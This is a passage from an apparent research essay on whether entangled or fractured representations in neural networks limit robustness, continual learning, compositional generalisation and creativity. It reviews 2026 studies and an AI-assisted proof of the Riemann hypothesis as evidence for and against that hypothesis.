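Requiring ten successes also lowers the score by itself. The last column of the table gives the scores we would expect if GPT-5 failed 4.1% of the time on every kind of version and its errors were independent.

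| Versions that must all succeed | GPT-5 | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Original and three rewordings | 90.4% | 84.6% |
| Original and three with an extra instruction | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| Original and three with an altered request | 88.7% | 84.6% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 65.8% |

GPT-5 was therefore more consistent than it would have been if its errors were independent. Rewording alone caused a drop of 5.5 percentage points, or about 30 of the 541 prompts. This inconsistency is real but much smaller than one would infer from the 18.3% figure.

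Dong and colleagues also showed how such failures can disappear. When they trained a model with 7 billion weights on similar variants, its reliability rose steadily, while training on unrelated instructions slightly lowered it. One would expect extra training on neighbouring cases to help a fractured model, but it could also lead a model to unify its methods.

Newer tests have had mixed results. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered multiple-choice questions and found average drops in performance of about 0.5% to 7.5% for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, depending on the kind of change. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in its thinking mode by an average of 14.7 percentage points. But a typing error can remove information from a question, so even a model with well-factored representations may do worse.

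*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests models on 100 school mathematics problems used in a 2024 study that Kumar and colleagues cite. In the 2024 study, one added clause cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%. In the new test, distracting context caused a collapse only in gpt-4o-mini, a small older model. Models still failed to decline unanswerable questions, especially those with an impossible premise. These failures may have more to do with training that rewards giving an answer than with how a model represents arithmetic.

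### Learning without forgetting

Networks often lose old abilities when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The most relevant work is *Unified factored representations resist catastrophic forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026), which Sheppard and colleagues cite as evidence that Picbreeder networks are suited to continual learning. They list it as forthcoming, and it does not appear to be public yet, so outside readers cannot assess its design or results.

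*Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026) supports this argument, stating that entanglement and fracture both let an update for one experience disrupt what a network learned from others. The paper favours sparse representations, in which few units are active at once, so an update affects little else. But it also states that training for generalisation typically produces entangled representations. This fits poorly with the prediction that entanglement harms generalisation, and suggests that a network may have to give up some generalisation to retain what it has already learned.

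Forgetting isn't specific to gradient descent either. *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports it in language models trained with evolution strategies. Hoy and colleagues also measured a fall in general knowledge after a model had learned four tasks that way.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Tests with new combinations give more direct evidence on generalisation. For example, a vision model may have seen many cats sitting on people but no person sitting on a cat. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what a model's final activity must look like for a simple readout to recognise the parts of a new combination.

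They proved that under certain conditions, the activity z must be a sum with one term for each concept:

z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k

Each term depends only on the value of its own concept, such as an object's colour or shape, and changes to different concepts move the activity in perpendicular directions. The proof assumes that each concept has two values, that the readout takes weighted sums and learns by gradient descent, and that training the readout on a different suitable set of examples wouldn't change its predictions. Uselis and colleagues call the last assumption an idealisation.

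They then tested existing vision models by training readouts on 10% of the combinations and evaluating them on unseen ones. A sum of separate parts explained roughly 40–60% of the variation in the models' activity, and the models it described better also recognised new combinations better.

The correlation is between models that also differ in size and training data, and either could improve both scores. The proof also makes the result less surprising, because a sum of separate parts is close to what a simple readout needs to work on new combinations. The study doesn't show whether such models are more creative or learn new tasks faster. It also measures only the final activity, so it can't detect duplicated computation in earlier layers.

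Separating things can also do harm if they interact. Light at the window might mean early morning in summer but late morning in winter. Someone who thinks about the time and the season separately learns nothing about the time from the light. Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, measures the cost of this mistake by comparing two ideal observers:

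factorization regret = Σ P_joint ln(P_joint / P_naive)

The sum runs over the possible values of the variable that matters. P_joint is the belief of an observer who considers all the variables together, and P_naive is the belief of an observer who updates each belief separately. If the first observer is 90% sure that it is early and the second is undecided, the regret is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

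Schwarcz trained two kinds of recurrent network on such problems. One learned all its weights, while the other, an echo state network, had fixed random internal weights and learned only its readout. The fully trained network reached the best possible accuracy. The echo state network did no better than an observer who treats the variables separately, and it sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence. When only one variable mattered, the gap disappeared.

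In another experiment, a network learned how variables interact and then handled combinations it had never practised. This worked only when its world contained enough variables. With fewer, it learned the training variables but could not transfer what it had learned, which fits the idea that variety encourages reusable representations. Unlike the skull experiment, neither of these experiments compares an orderly network with a tangled one that performs equally well in training. They do show that a good representation has to track interactions as well as separate what is independent.

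The effect of entanglement on creativity has been tested least. When Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's visitors with vision-language models, the resulting images were clearly different in kind from those people had bred. But models and people differ in many ways besides how factored their representations are, so the comparison can't show whether entanglement caused the difference.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

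In autumn 2026, AI systems helped to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, although they should struggle at the frontier of knowledge if entanglement is worst there. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow than the one OpenAI had released in September.

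These results are harder to discount than a benchmark score. Kumar and colleagues imagine two students who both excel at a mathematics Olympiad, but only one goes on to achieve anything new. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however, so either Claude represents the relevant mathematics well or entanglement didn't stop it from contributing something new. Both possibilities count against a strong version of the prediction.

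A defender of the hypothesis could reply that search and checking make up for poor representations. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checking, about one attempt in 38,000 succeeds. If a program catches every wrong step and the model can try each step up to three times, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Dong and colleagues found a similar effect in instruction following. With three attempts per prompt and a program to pick out a correct one, a model with 4 billion weights became more reliable than the best open model in their study, which has 70 billion weights and had one attempt.

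Limiting the number of attempts would test this reply. If checking hides a weakness, a model that depends on checking should do much worse with only one attempt. But a checker can only reject bad ideas, and something still has to propose good ones. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

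Another reply is that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can give a model practice with reliable feedback even on problems that nobody has solved. They can't do this for new kinds of art or for many scientific hypotheses. One could test how well models do on equally novel problems, some that a program can check and some that experts have to judge. If models did much better on the checkable problems, that would fit this reply, but it would be weak evidence for entanglement, since the models may have practised more on such problems.

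The proof is also untidy. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, writes that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called unreadable. This doesn't show that Claude's representations are disorderly, as the trained skull's are beneath its correct surface, because a proof is a model's output, not its representation, and formal proofs are long partly because they spell out every detail. Researchers could search the 17 million lines for lemmas proved several times. Many duplicates would show that the process of writing the proof was fractured, though not that Claude's weights are.

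Finally, models may still need far more data than people do, or depend on people to choose a promising direction. Sheppard and colleagues argue that human-level sample efficiency, continual learning and creativity remain difficult. Sample efficiency is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can invent a small formal system and count how many examples people and models need to learn it. The Riemann proof is little evidence of whether people or models are better at choosing a direction, because Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together.

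All these replies could be right, but together they risk making the hypothesis impossible to refute, because its defenders could count every failure as evidence of entanglement and attribute every success to search. The hypothesis would be easier to test if researchers first measured how entangled a model's representations are in some area and then predicted how well the model would do there.

### Changing the representation and nothing else

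No result yet shows that making a large model more factored makes it more capable. The closest result is that a learned regulariser led to faster grokking, but this was only in small transformers, and the speedup may not have come from better factoring.

The skull networks allow a cleaner comparison, since the evolved and trained versions have the same architecture and produce the same picture. Researchers could give both an extra input that says which picture to draw, then use gradient descent to teach each one to draw a second skull, this one with an open mouth. They would count the training steps each network needs and check how well it still draws the first skull. They should also include a network that gradient descent has made more orderly, to separate the effect of order from that of evolution.

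The experiment would need two versions of a large model with the same architecture, data and training error, one of which demonstrably reuses its mechanisms more. Both would then learn rare combinations and a series of new tasks. If the more factored version needed fewer examples and forgot less, and several other ways of making models more factored had the same effect, factoring itself would be the likely cause. Researchers would first need a way to measure which of two large models is more factored.
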